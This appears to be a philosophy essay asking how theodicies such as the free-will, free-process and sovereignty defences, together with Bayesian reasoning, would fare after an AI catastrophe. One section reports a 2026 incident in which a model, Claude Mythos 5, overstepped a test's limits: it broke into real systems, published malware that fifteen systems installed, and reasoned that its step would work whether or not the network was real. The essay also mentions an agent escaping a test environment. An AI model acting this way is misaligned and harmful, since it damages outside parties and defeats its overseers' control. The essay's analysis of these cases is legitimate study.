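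The answer depends on what kind of autonomy the AI system has. A computer virus is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it is implausible that God would let eight billion people die to preserve that kind of autonomy. An AI system's autonomy would have the value that Plantinga and Swinburne find in human freedom only if the system understood right and wrong and could choose either. But then it would be a moral agent, and the harm it chose to do would be ordinary moral evil. If it were not a moral agent, the free-will defence would not apply to its choices. Classifying the evil as artificial would not change either conclusion.

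Some believers have explained earthquakes as the work of malevolent non-human creatures, an idea van Inwagen calls notorious. A hostile AI with free will would be such a creature, but believing in it would not require faith. God would then have to respect the AI's freedom as well as its builders', but the victims would still have the same complaint.

It is unclear whether anything people build could be free in this sense. Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, says that people who want to make a robot both programmed and free may glimpse the dilemma God faced in making us: how a creature can be free if its maker is responsible for every ingredient, instruction and process that went into it.

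If engineers could settle everything about a system's character and it could still be free, then God could have made human beings both free and reliably good, which is what Mackie asked for. If freedom instead requires the maker to leave something unsettled, engineers would have to leave part of the system's character open, and it is hard to say what should settle it. A random number generator would not make the system free. Floridi and Sanders remark that a person who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions you make by tossing it, but that does not make the coin free.

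Developers give AI systems autonomy because a system that needs no supervision is more useful. That is a good reason to let a system book flights. But if a company watched its system attack a hospital's computers and declined to stop it out of respect for the system's choices, nobody would accept the excuse. Proponents of the free will defence say that God permits human wrongdoing for a similar reason. They can reply that human freedom is worth far more than anything a present AI system has, and their defence depends on that claim.

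Floridi and Sanders point out that human makers face no problem of evil of their own. Because people are fallible, have incomplete knowledge, may be malevolent and often work at cross-purposes, it is not puzzling that the things they make do harm. A developer whose system killed people could cite ignorance, competition or a deadline as an excuse. God faces no competition or deadlines, and even Swinburne's God could claim only a little ignorance. The comparison with developers may help explain why God would want to make independent creatures, but developers' excuses for losing control would not excuse God.

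### Whether an AI system could count as a free process

If an AI system has no freedom for God to respect, a believer might still say that God respects the workings of the physical world. John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest, explained natural evil this way in his *free-process defence*, which Lumbreras (2026) summarises in *Revisiting Natural Evil*. On this view, God made a world with reliable laws as a sign of respect for the autonomy of creation. Gravity keeps the cosmos in order and also kills people who fall off roofs. God does not will each of these deaths, but without regular laws people could not predict the effects of their actions or take responsibility for them.

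Lumbreras supports the defence with the science of complex systems, which have many parts that interact and feed back on one another. In such systems a small cause can have an enormous effect. The frequency *f* of events of size *s* often follows a power law,

*f* = *C* / *s*ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants. If *k* were 2, disasters ten times as large would be a hundred times as rare, but there would be no size at which they became impossible. Lumbreras argues that the features that make disasters possible also make life possible. If the rock in the earth's mantle did not churn, for example, the planet's magnetic field would weaken and it would probably lose its atmosphere, as some scientists think Mars did.

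Lumbreras also mentions failures in human-made systems, including the stock market crash of 1987, when automated trading amplified minor shocks, and the blackout that hit Spain in April 2025. A large AI system seems to fit the description too, because it has a huge number of simple parts whose combined behaviour can surprise the people who built it. Lumbreras does not apply the defence to AI, but someone could argue that God lets such a system run for the same reason that God lets the mantle churn.

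Lumbreras defends God's allowing earthquakes by arguing that a world without such processes would have no life in it. That argument does not work for AI, because people lived for some 300,000 years without it, and a world where nobody could build a fatal system would still have life. A defender could answer that the laws that allow brains to work also allow computer chips to work, and that perhaps God could not have had one without the other. That might explain why the laws of nature permit a fatal system, but not why God would refuse to make a single exception to them. Defenders usually say that exceptions would spoil the regularity people rely on, but after extinction nobody would be left to rely on it.

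The defence also does not excuse the builders. An engineer whose bridge falls down cannot blame gravity, even though gravity pulled it down. If a free process killed everyone because people had set it up badly, the regularity of nature would be only part of the explanation. A full explanation would also have to include God's reason for letting people set it up.

Dorobantu describes a further difficulty, which the theologian John Puddefoot raised in 1996. Theists often say that evolution, with all its pain, was the only way for God to produce creatures as intelligent as we are. But if people can make intelligent, sentient beings by programming them, God had an easier way and did not take it. Puddefoot concluded that suffering must be valuable in itself, and that a robot would have to feel pain and face death before it could have an intelligence like ours. It is risky for a theist to depend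 on this claim, because it would be wrong if somebody built a humanlike mind that had never suffered.

### Harm that nobody intended

Few people expect AI developers to kill everyone on purpose, but Riedener uses Aquinas to argue that a catastrophe nobody wanted could still be a moral evil. Aquinas held that it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. This principle, known as the *doctrine of double effect*, requires that the harm not be out of proportion to the good one is aiming at and that there be no less harmful way to achieve that good. Aquinas also thought that someone who kills by accident, but without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. Riedener's example is an academic who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting.

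Riedener argued in 2021 that developers who raced ahead would fail these conditions, because the safety measures available to them would sacrifice little of the good they hope for. A developer today might object that waiting could lose much of that good if a less careful rival finished first. A developer who made this objection would be accepting Aquinas's test, because the dispute would be over whether the harm is necessary. The developer would also need evidence that the rival was less careful.

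Aquinas thought that consequences that follow only rarely and by accident do not make an action worse. Riedener rejects this, because it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they kill someone below only 5% of the time. A much smaller chance of extinction would matter, since even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

Riedener goes further and argues that if we died out because we could not control our own technology, we would be guilty of pride, which Aquinas considered the most grievous of sins, because we would have overestimated our mastery of what we had made. The charge would often be fair, but people can overestimate their mastery without being proud. A team might test a system for years, pay critics to find faults in it, stop work twice when they found some, and still get it wrong. That mistake would not look much like pride. Riedener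 could reply that, with so much at stake, it was proud to attempt the work at all.

### A misconfigured test in 2026

Several kinds of failure can combine, as they did in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in a report published in September 2026. Its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen real systems installed it.

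When the company first reported three of these incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept treating the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' behaviour. The September assessment concluded that the reasoning had been biased. There had been plenty of evidence that the network was real. When researchers replayed the worst incident with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 behaved much as it had before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

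The human share of the responsibility is fairly easy to describe. Somebody misconfigured the environment. Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on its released models, as is standard in such tests. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Employees found the other version much more usable, so the company chose that one. It now thinks leaving out the extra training was a mistake and attributes it to imperfect information. None of this was malicious, and some of it may have been reasonable at the time, but Aquinas would ask whether the people who made each decision had taken due care.

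It is harder to say whether the model shares the blame. Suppose a foreman tells a demolition worker that a building is empty, but the worker hears voices inside and presses the button anyway. We would blame them both. If the foreman had instead used a machine with a microphone, we would blame him and whoever designed the machine. Parts of Mythos 5's written reasoning make it look like the worker. When it saw signs that the internet was real, it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. We would seriously blame a person who wrote that. But Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and something with no beliefs cannot ignore a danger it believes in. Even if the model deserves some blame, that does not reduce the blame the people involved deserve.

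This kind of harm can follow from a human decision as well as from a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

That difference matters to the free-will defence because nobody chose the misconfiguration. The testers wanted a closed environment, and they would have had one if God had quietly corrected the setting. If a catastrophe depended on a slip like this, God could prevent it without overriding anyone's choice. Swinburne's worry about carelessness gives God a good reason to leave most slips alone, but a much weaker reason to allow one that would kill everyone.

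### Three catastrophes and an asteroid

An asteroid that killed everyone would be a natural evil on any of these definitions if nobody could have seen or stopped it. If people could have stopped it and did not bother, Floridi and Sanders would call the result a moral evil, as they would a death from smallpox. Riedener thinks letting an asteroid destroy us might be less grave than destroying ourselves, but still a moral failure on a large scale.

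If someone used AI to destroy humanity on purpose, that would plainly be moral evil with the AI only as the weapon, just as it would be if they steered an asteroid into the earth. The free-will defence applies to this choice as well as it does to any murder, but its proponents would still have to explain why God let one person's choice affect everyone.

Developers who raced each other despite knowing the danger would be more like two mining companies towing an asteroid into a low orbit for its metals. Each knows that the asteroid might fall and thinks the other will go ahead anyway. Neither wants an impact, but an impact would be a moral evil because neither took due care. A defender of free will could point to the many free choices that led to it. But the companies chose to pursue the metal and take the risk, so God could have respected those choices and still have let the asteroid miss.

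A catastrophe caused by an honest error would be a different case. Suppose that astronomers find an asteroid with a small chance of hitting the earth and, after checking their calculations for years, send a mission to push it away. The asteroid has a crack that no instrument could have detected, so the push breaks it up and it destroys us, when it would otherwise have missed. The astronomers caused the catastrophe but did nothing wrong. The traditional definitions make it a natural evil because no human agent was culpable, but that is an odd name for a catastrophe that people caused.

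An AI catastrophe that careful people caused by mistake would be equally hard to classify, and the term "artificial evil" seems most useful for this case. But the term would not explain why God permitted the catastrophe. A believer could offer the explanations people give for earthquakes, such as the regularity of nature or a good that we cannot see. Swinburne could add that God had trusted the developers with something important, but everyone would have died even though the developers deserved that trust.

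## Whether humanity could be said to have chosen it

Free-will explanations of evil usually involve one wrongdoer, such as Curley Smith, who takes a bribe. An AI catastrophe might instead result from the free decisions of several rival companies, even though nobody decided that it should happen. Poston argues in *Social Evil* that such suffering is neither natural evil, because people's choices cause it, nor moral evil, because it need not involve anyone misusing their freedom.

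Poston's example is a drought in Los Angeles. The city will get through it if most residents stop watering their gardens. But one garden makes no difference to the reservoirs, so each resident does best to keep watering, and if everyone reasons this way, the city runs out of water. Poston concludes that "the road to hell is paved with Pareto improvements". In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that helps somebody and harms nobody, and every resident who keeps watering makes one.

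### A race between two laboratories

A race to build AI can have the same structure with only two participants. Suppose that the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is 1% if both laboratories hold back, 5% if one of them races, and 10% if both do. Each laboratory gives a disaster a score of 0. If there is no disaster, it gives 100 to having a clear lead, 90 to sharing the lead and 70 to coming second. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives the following table, with A's result first. (The numbers are invented, but many others would give the same pattern.)

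| | **B holds back** | **B races** |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 89.1, 89.1 | 66.5, 95 |
| **A races** | 95, 66.5 | 81, 81 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (95 rather than 89.1) or races (81 rather than 66.5). The same is true for B, so both race and get 81, when both could have had 89.1 by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard example in game theory of sensible choices that leave everyone who makes them worse off.

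Both choices are free, even in the libertarian sense. A has a strong reason to race, but nothing forces it to, and people often act against strong reasons. Yet neither laboratory chooses the outcome, because the outcome depends on both A's choice of row and B's choice of column in the table.

The table also leaves out almost everyone affected. When both laboratories race instead of holding back, the risk to eight billion people rises by nine percentage points, an expected loss of 720 million lives.

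This makes the laboratories harder to excuse than Poston's gardeners. He thinks a gardener may be blameless because the city's fate does not depend on any one garden. In the table, each laboratory that races adds four or five percentage points to the risk of killing everyone. A junior engineer who would be replaced within a week if she resigned is more like the gardener, but the people who run the laboratories are not.

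Better people might not escape the dilemma either. Poston considers the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards's idea that a truly virtuous person loves all beings and seeks their good. Two such people would cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but Poston thinks larger groups could still fail. He imagines ten saints who run orphanages and share donors. Each makes a few extra phone calls to get a particular child the toy fire truck he wants, and the donors get so tired of the calls that they give less. Similarly, several laboratories might race because each sincerely believed that the world would be safer if it came first.

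A small change in what the laboratories want would make a large difference. Suppose a clear lead is worth only 93 to them and second place is worth 80. Racing against a rival that holds back then scores about 88.4, slightly less than the 89.1 from holding back together. If the rival races, holding back still scores worse than racing, at 76 compared with 81. Each laboratory would therefore hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. In this situation, which game theorists call an *assurance game*, a believable promise might be enough to prevent the race.

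### What developers said in November 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies have recently described their situation in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei says he thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He wants the industry to slow down but considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

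Anthropic had already slowed down a little. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints Amodei's announcement that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September,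 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

Calls for everyone to slow down are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for a slowdown, because it gains whenever its rivals hold back. Delays that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence, though critics think these have been far too short. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research better ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon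 who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

Still, these statements make it hard to say that nobody saw a future catastrophe coming or could have avoided it. The developers know the danger, they can slow down alone at some disadvantage to themselves, and they have asked one another to slow down together. If they raced anyway and everyone died, a defender of free will could fairly say that particular people had chosen badly, but it would not follow that humanity had.

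### Whether humanity is the kind of group that can choose

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. A group of this kind has its own beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently, usually because its members have a procedure for settling what the group thinks. Its conclusions can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose a company's three directors agree to release a system only if it is both safe and useful, and they vote as follows:

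| | **Is it safe?** | **Is it useful?** | **Release it?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority views contradict the rule the directors agreed on, so the board cannot adopt them all. If it follows the majority votes on safety and usefulness, the company will release a system that two of its three directors wanted to hold back. We would naturally call this the company's decision. List and Pettit think a group can be responsible for such a decision if it faced a morally important choice, could judge the options, and controlled which one it took.

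AI companies and most governments meet these conditions, but humanity doesn't, because it has no procedure for turning eight billion opinions into a decision. The United Nations comes closest to providing one. Altman asked its Security Council in September to have countries adopt shared standards, but nobody has given the UN the power to decide for everyone whether a company may build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far such systems should exceed human intelligence, but it is unclear how society could do so.

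Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act together. If several passengers on an underground train watch one man attack another, and together they could easily restrain the attacker, they share the blame for not doing so. If it is unclear what they should do, they may still be to blame for not organising themselves to decide.

Governments that watched a reckless race and never met to discuss it would be much like these passengers, but babies and a farmer who had never heard of the companies involved would not. On this view, then, many people would be responsible, but humanity as a whole would not. Those people would be to blame for failing to make a collective choice, so there would be no collective choice for God to respect.

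Many of the people who invested in the companies, voted for lax regulation or paid for a subscription would also deserve a little blame. But a student who paid £20 a month for help with her essays has not chosen the end of the human race, and millions of choices like hers do not add up to a choice to end it.

Van Inwagen's story of a whole generation that turned away from God avoids this problem, because everyone in that generation took part. The priest who wrote of the species' freedom to fail cannot say that everyone took part in causing an AI catastrophe. To say that humanity chose it, he would need either a unanimous choice or a procedure that made the choice of a few count as everyone's, and at present there is neither.

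### Structures of sin

Catholic teaching can describe wrongdoing that is larger than any one person's without treating society as a person. In his encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), Pope John Paul II wrote of *structures of sin*. Individuals create these structures through their own sins, strengthen them and make them hard to remove, and the structures then lead other people to sin. He thought two attitudes were especially typical of them: the desire for profit and the thirst for power, when people will do anything to satisfy them.

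An AI race could become a structure of this kind. The first executives to cut short their safety tests might do so out of greed. Their rivals would then feel they had to do the same, and five years later a new chief executive who was not especially greedy would take over a company that could not survive without shortcuts. In September 2026, Amodei himself warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom.

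The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was less hopeful about groups. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that groups are more selfish than the people in them, partly because they make use of their members' unselfishness. A soldier who gives his life for his country also adds to its power to bully its neighbours. In the same way, engineers who give up their weekends out of loyalty to their colleagues make their company a more dangerous competitor. (Poston has heard that Niebuhr later thought "Immoral Man and Very Immoral Society" would have been a better title.)

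Niebuhr concluded that moral appeals would not restrain powerful groups unless some power also opposed them. Amodei has more faith that companies will follow a good example. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he does not think example is enough, because he also wants legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors.

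Neither theologian's account makes the catastrophe an act of humanity as a whole. John Paul II had already ruled that out in *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984), where he wrote that a structure or a society cannot itself perform moral acts. He held that social sins come from many personal sins. These include the sins of people who could have prevented an evil but did not, out of laziness, fear or indifference, and of people who take refuge in the supposed impossibility of changing the world. An executive who told himself that the AI race would go on without him might belong in the last group, unless he had good evidence for it.

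Structures of sin don't excuse individuals, though they can reduce the blame by making it harder to do right. Poston describes how small the wrongs can be compared with their consequences. When Croatia moved towards independence in the early 1990s, its leaders couldn't know whether Serbs in the army and police would stay loyal, since a disloyal officer would make the same promises as a loyal one. The leaders dismissed the Serbs, and so helped start the revolt they had feared. Poston claims only that the bad intentions of those involved don't explain the scale of the war, not that everyone meant well.

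A defender of free will can use this account because, if the race is a structure of sin, the catastrophe comes from real wrongdoing rather than just bad luck in a game. But the account also makes the defence harder, because the more the structure excuses the people in it, the less free they were, and the less freedom there was for God to protect by not intervening.

### What freedom God would be protecting

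If God rescued someone Stalin had sent to the Gulag, Stalin would not get what he wanted. The AI laboratories, like the companies towing the asteroid, do not want a disaster, so God could prevent one and still respect their choice. Swinburne would object that a risk is not real if God has secretly removed it. But then God would be protecting the freedom to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it.

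God could also help the laboratories without deciding anything for them. In the assurance game, each laboratory holds back if it knows that the other will. An honest leaked email might be enough to show each that the other will hold back. It would leave both as free as before and give them the kind of knowledge that Swinburne thinks responsible people need.

A more promising answer draws on Poston, who thinks that discussions of evil have focused too much on individuals. He thinks theists should consider whether some traits of whole societies are valuable enough to explain why God permits social evil. He does not name one, but the ability to make and keep agreements seems a good candidate. If the world's nations and companies learned to restrain themselves together, humanity would become closer to an agent, and God could not simply give us that achievement.

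This is a good reason for God to let people face dilemmas, but it is hard to see why one of them should be fatal. People can learn to cooperate by sharing water and fishing grounds, where some would survive a failure and could try again. Poston has a related worry about the suggestion that God protected people from such dilemmas until they first sinned. He thinks it would be harsh if earlier wrongdoing meant that using freedom *properly* now led to disaster.

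### Molto on God as a foreign state

All these defences appeal to a human choice that God might respect. Molto (2024), in *A New Defence against the Problem of Evil*, argues instead that humanity has a right to run its own affairs, whether or not it runs them well.

Molto starts from Sterba's comparison of God to a just state. He agrees that God is like a state in some ways, since both make laws, pass judgment and have far more power than any individual. But he asks which state God resembles. We praise a passer-by who prevents a murder, and we would probably praise an alien from another galaxy who did the same. But if a foreign government sent agents over the border to prevent murders, many people would object, at least if the local government was legitimate, worked reasonably well and opposed the interference.

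Molto takes the dominant view in political philosophy to be that a state has the right to govern its citizens because they consent to it. Human beings have not consented to God's government. So he thinks it is at least as reasonable to compare God to a foreign state, and us to the citizens of an independent country, as to compare God to our own state. If God is like a foreign state, it would generally be wrong for God to intervene in human affairs, even for our benefit.

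Molto accepts Sterba's requirements for God and thinks his own view answers Sterba better than the free-will defence does. A drunk driver who has killed someone may sincerely wish that somebody had taken away the car keys. If God let him drive in order to give him freedom, God gave him a good that he would morally prefer not to have had, which Sterba's requirements forbid. On Molto's view, God is respecting a right that belongs to humanity, not giving the driver a benefit at the victim's expense, and Sterba requires God to prevent evils only when this violates nobody's rights.

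Salamon (2021) made an earlier argument similar to Molto's in *The Sovereignty of Humanity and Social Responsibility for Evil Prevention*. Salamon argues that God never intervenes to prevent evils, because respect for human sovereignty is a greater good that justifies not intervening. Molto claims only that intervention is wrong in general, and he treats sovereignty as a right rather than a good to weigh against others.

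The other half of Molto's defence explains why the suffering that God leaves alone exists in the first place. He argues that no human could have existed without being human, and that the human species could not have had a very different evolutionary history. Pain was an important part of that history, so not even God could have created *us* without it. God could have created creatures just like us from nothing, but they would have belonged to another species. Molto leaves open why pain continued once humans existed, and why God did not prefer a similar species whose creation required no pain. An AI catastrophe raises the second question again, because God could presumably have preferred a species that was better at keeping agreements.

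Molto's defence has two advantages when applied to an AI catastrophe. The right it relies on belongs to everyone, so he does not have to say that the freedom of a few engineers outweighs everybody else's lives. The defence also covers both honest mistakes and crimes, because a country's sovereignty does not depend on whether its troubles are anyone's fault.

### Whether a foreign state would have to stand aside

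Molto does not discuss extinction, which seems to be the hardest case for his comparison. Foreign governments did very little during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and most people now think they should have done more. Self-determination is meant to let a people live by its own decisions, and staying out does not serve that purpose when the people is being wiped out. Foreign governments also have practical reasons for caution that God would not have, because armies kill civilians and often stay too long.

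Since Molto says only that intervention is wrong *in general*, he could allow an exception here. That would make his view more plausible, but it would no longer explain why God permitted extinction.

Sovereignty also does not rule out every kind of help. A government that detects a tsunami heading for a neighboring country can warn it without violating its sovereignty. God could warn a laboratory about a fatal flaw and leave it to decide what to do. To explain why God did not, Molto would have to argue that humanity has a right not to be told.

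Another difficulty is that Molto's example involves a legitimate local government that opposes interference, whereas humanity has no world government that could oppose it. He could reply that the right belongs to the people, not their rulers, just as colonised peoples had a right to govern themselves before they had their own states. This reply is reasonable, because a group can hold a right without being an agent in List and Pettit's sense. But colonised peoples made it fairly clear that they wanted the foreigners to leave. Humanity has never asked God to stay away, and its silence might be treated like that of an unconscious patient, who paramedics assume would want to live when nobody can speak for him.

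Molto holds that a good God would not intervene in human affairs without our consent. But many people would ask for help. Believers pray for protection every day, and many of them call God their king, which looks like the consent that Molto thinks is missing. Molto could answer that some citizens cannot invite in a foreign army on behalf of the rest, and that atheists have not asked God to intervene. But an embassy may shelter people who come to its door, even if their neighbours object. God could similarly keep alive a few thousand of those who had asked, without governing anyone else, and so prevent human extinction.

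Molto's comparison is even weaker if AI systems seize control and leave people alive. A country that respects its neighbour's independence can still help it resist an invader. If humanity has a right to govern itself, God could protect that right by stopping the machines, without overruling any human government.

God's decision not to intervene is easier to defend if people give up control gradually and lawfully. A foreign state may think its neighbour foolish to vote to join a union it can never leave, but it has no right to cancel the vote. God might see a slow transfer of power to AI in the same way, provided that people had really voted for it. This defence would be harder to make a generation later, when people who had never had a vote asked God to restore their independence.

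## What a catastrophe, or the risk of one, would show about God

A believer who can explain why God might permit an AI catastrophe still has to ask whether such a catastrophe would make God's existence less likely. That depends on how probable the catastrophe would be if God exists and how probable it would be if God does not.

Callahan (2022), in *What to Expect from the God of History*, gives a simple example of Bayesian reasoning. She asks her partner to water the houseplants while she is away, and comes home to find them drooping. The plants had a 75% chance of drooping if he forgot and a 5% chance if he remembered, so the drooping is evidence that he forgot. If she had thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 94% sure that he forgot.

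### How Rowe and Draper use evil as evidence

Rowe later restated his argument from the fawn's suffering in terms of probability, and added the case of a child who suffered violent abuse. His evidence was that no good we know of justifies God in permitting these two evils. This is certain to be true if there is no God, because nothing can justify a God who does not exist. Rowe guessed that it had about an even chance of being true if there is a God. Someone who was 50% sure of God's existence should then drop to 33%.

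Callahan objects that we learn from the fawn simply that we can't see a good reason for its suffering, and that Rowe's statement leaves out part of this. She illustrates the problem with oat milk. If we can't see a reason for the fawn's suffering, then the claim that oat milk contains calcium *and* we can see such a reason is false. That claim is certain to be false if oat milk has no calcium, but not if it has some. So by Rowe's method, the fawn would be evidence that oat milk contains no calcium.

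She also objects that we already know of countless evils for which we can see no reason. Anyone who still thinks there may be a God should expect not to see a reason for the next one either.

Draper compared belief in God with the hypothesis that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth results from benevolent or malevolent acts by non-human persons. He called this the *hypothesis of indifference*. Pain and pleasure have biological roles, as when pain keeps an animal away from fire. Draper thought this fitted the hypothesis of indifference much better than it fitted a world made by a good God.

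His hypothesis would be awkward to use after an AI catastrophe. If the AI system were a person and killed people out of malice, the hypothesis would be false even if there were no God, because a non-human person would have acted malevolently. A better rival to theism in this case is *naturalism*, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world.

### What people judge to be likely

Draper's argument depends on a judgement about what a good God would probably do. Church and colleagues describe a survey that tested whether other people share that judgement. Participants imagined two planets much like Earth. An all-powerful and wholly good God created Planet X and is involved in the lives of its people. On Planet Y, the condition of the people has nothing to do with supernatural beings. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each planet would have a mix of pain and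 pleasure similar to ours.

About 41% gave Planet Y the higher rating, and 28% put it at least two points higher. The average was 4.83 for Planet Y and 4.41 for Planet X. This is much more agreement than Rowe got, but a gap of less than half a point is weak support for Draper, who thought the difference in probability was large. Atheists and agnostics were more likely to agree with him, and the sample contained too many of them. Believers may have rated Planet X highly because they already think God made the earth. To avoid this, the researchers are designing versions without the religious language, such as one about what the world would look like if a wholly good AI governed it.

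The survey about Rowe's fawn is harder to interpret. In *Empirical Challenges to the Evidential Problem of Evil*, McAllister, Church and colleagues report on 1,506 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about a fawn, a boar or a vulture, with or without a picture, and with or without a paragraph on how fires help forests. The researchers counted people as agreeing with Rowe only if they said the suffering could neither lead to an equal or greater good nor prevent an equal or greater evil.

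By this measure 75% disagreed with Rowe. The choice of animal made no significant difference, but the paragraph about forests cut agreement from 21.8% to 3.5%. Even among atheists, 55% disagreed, which suggests a problem with the questions. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether the good could have come about in some other way. An atheist can accept that a dead fawn fertilises the soil and still think that an omnipotent being could have fertilised it with leaves instead.

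Neither survey asked about human extinction or the loss of human control. Reading a paragraph on how well other animals would do without us might make extinction seem less pointless too, though probably not by as much.

### A worked example

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone thinks that theism and naturalism are equally likely. They give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance if naturalism is true, but only a 1% chance if God exists, because they think God would probably prevent it. If the catastrophe happened, the probability that God exists would fall to

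(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 9%.

If humanity came through safely, it would rise to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52%.

Survival is very weak evidence about whether God exists because it was likely either way. The next table keeps the chance of catastrophe under naturalism at 10% and varies the chance if God exists.

| **Chance of catastrophe if God exists** | **Probability of God after a catastrophe** | **Probability of God after survival** |
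|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% | 52% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 47% |

Groves, who is sure that Christ will intervene in time, belongs in the top row for extinction, as does a critic who thinks a good God would have to prevent it. Both think extinction would refute belief in such a God, though they disagree about whether he exists. Groves could choose a much higher number for disempowerment, since the creeds do not promise that people will stay in control.

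Swinburne and Molto both propose reasons for God to leave humanity alone, so the probability they assign to a catastrophe if God exists should be close to 10%, the probability if God does not exist. A catastrophe would then barely change their confidence that God exists. Van Inwagen allows for an occasional rescue. If that lowered the probability of a catastrophe to 8%, a catastrophe would reduce the probability that God exists from 50% to 44%. Jonas would choose exactly 10% because his God cannot interfere, but his God is not the all-powerful one whose existence is in question.

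For a follower of Calvin, the probability of a catastrophe, if God exists, depends on what God has decided to do. Someone who thought God was likely to punish humanity for its pride might set it at 20%, and a catastrophe would then *strengthen* their belief. Counting it as evidence would be fair only if they had chosen that figure before the catastrophe.

Sceptical theists would decline to choose a number, because they think we know too little about God's reasons. If the number could be anything from 0% to 100%, the probability that God exists after a catastrophe could be anything from 0% to 91%. The same may be true of what Church and colleagues call *moral immunity*, the view that the moral principles behind the problem of evil do not apply to God. Mark Murphy defends a form of this view in which God's reasons to promote our wellbeing do not require God to do so.

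Believers may also be unsure which of these views is right. Suppose someone divides their belief in God equally between Groves's view and Swinburne's. They would then put the chance of extinction, if God exists, at 5%, halfway between 0% and 10%, and extinction would lower the probability of God to 33%. All the remaining belief would be in Swinburne's kind of God. So a believer who had counted on a rescue could not switch to Swinburne's view afterwards and remain as confident as before. Callahan compares this sort of move to flat-earthers adding a government cover-up to their theory after seeing photographs from space.

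### Whether extinction would add to past horrors

Callahan argues that most evils, however terrible, are no new evidence against God. In her example, Meredith learns that her sister Isabel has been the victim of a violent crime. Meredith already knew that this happens to 20% of people like Isabel. If God exists, God permitted all the crimes behind that statistic, so Meredith has no reason to think that Isabel's chance would have been lower than about 20% with a God to protect her. Callahan adds that how common such crimes are may still be evidence against God.

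Someone who has reconciled God with the slave trade and the death camps has, by similar reasoning, already done the hard part of reconciling God with an AI catastrophe. This recalls Riedener's point about known misery.

However, Callahan's argument covers only the kinds of evil that we have learned from history to expect. She thinks a new flood that destroyed the whole world would be strong evidence against God, because believers have scriptural reasons to think God will never send one. She welcomes this result because she distrusts any reply to the problem of evil that implies nothing could count as evidence against God. She does not say whether human extinction would be more like the flood or the attack on Isabel.

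The answer depends partly on what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and argues that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind from those that do not. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of how people go extinct, which means their suffering and early deaths. On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is bad as well, because of everything that will now never happen. If *D* people die, *h* is the average harm to each, and *L* is the value of the lost future, then the badness of extinction is

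*h* × *D* on an equivalence view, and

*h* × *D* + *L* on a further-loss view.

If even a few thousand people survived and could rebuild, *L* would largely disappear. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. On an equivalence view, the last 1% adds about 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war.

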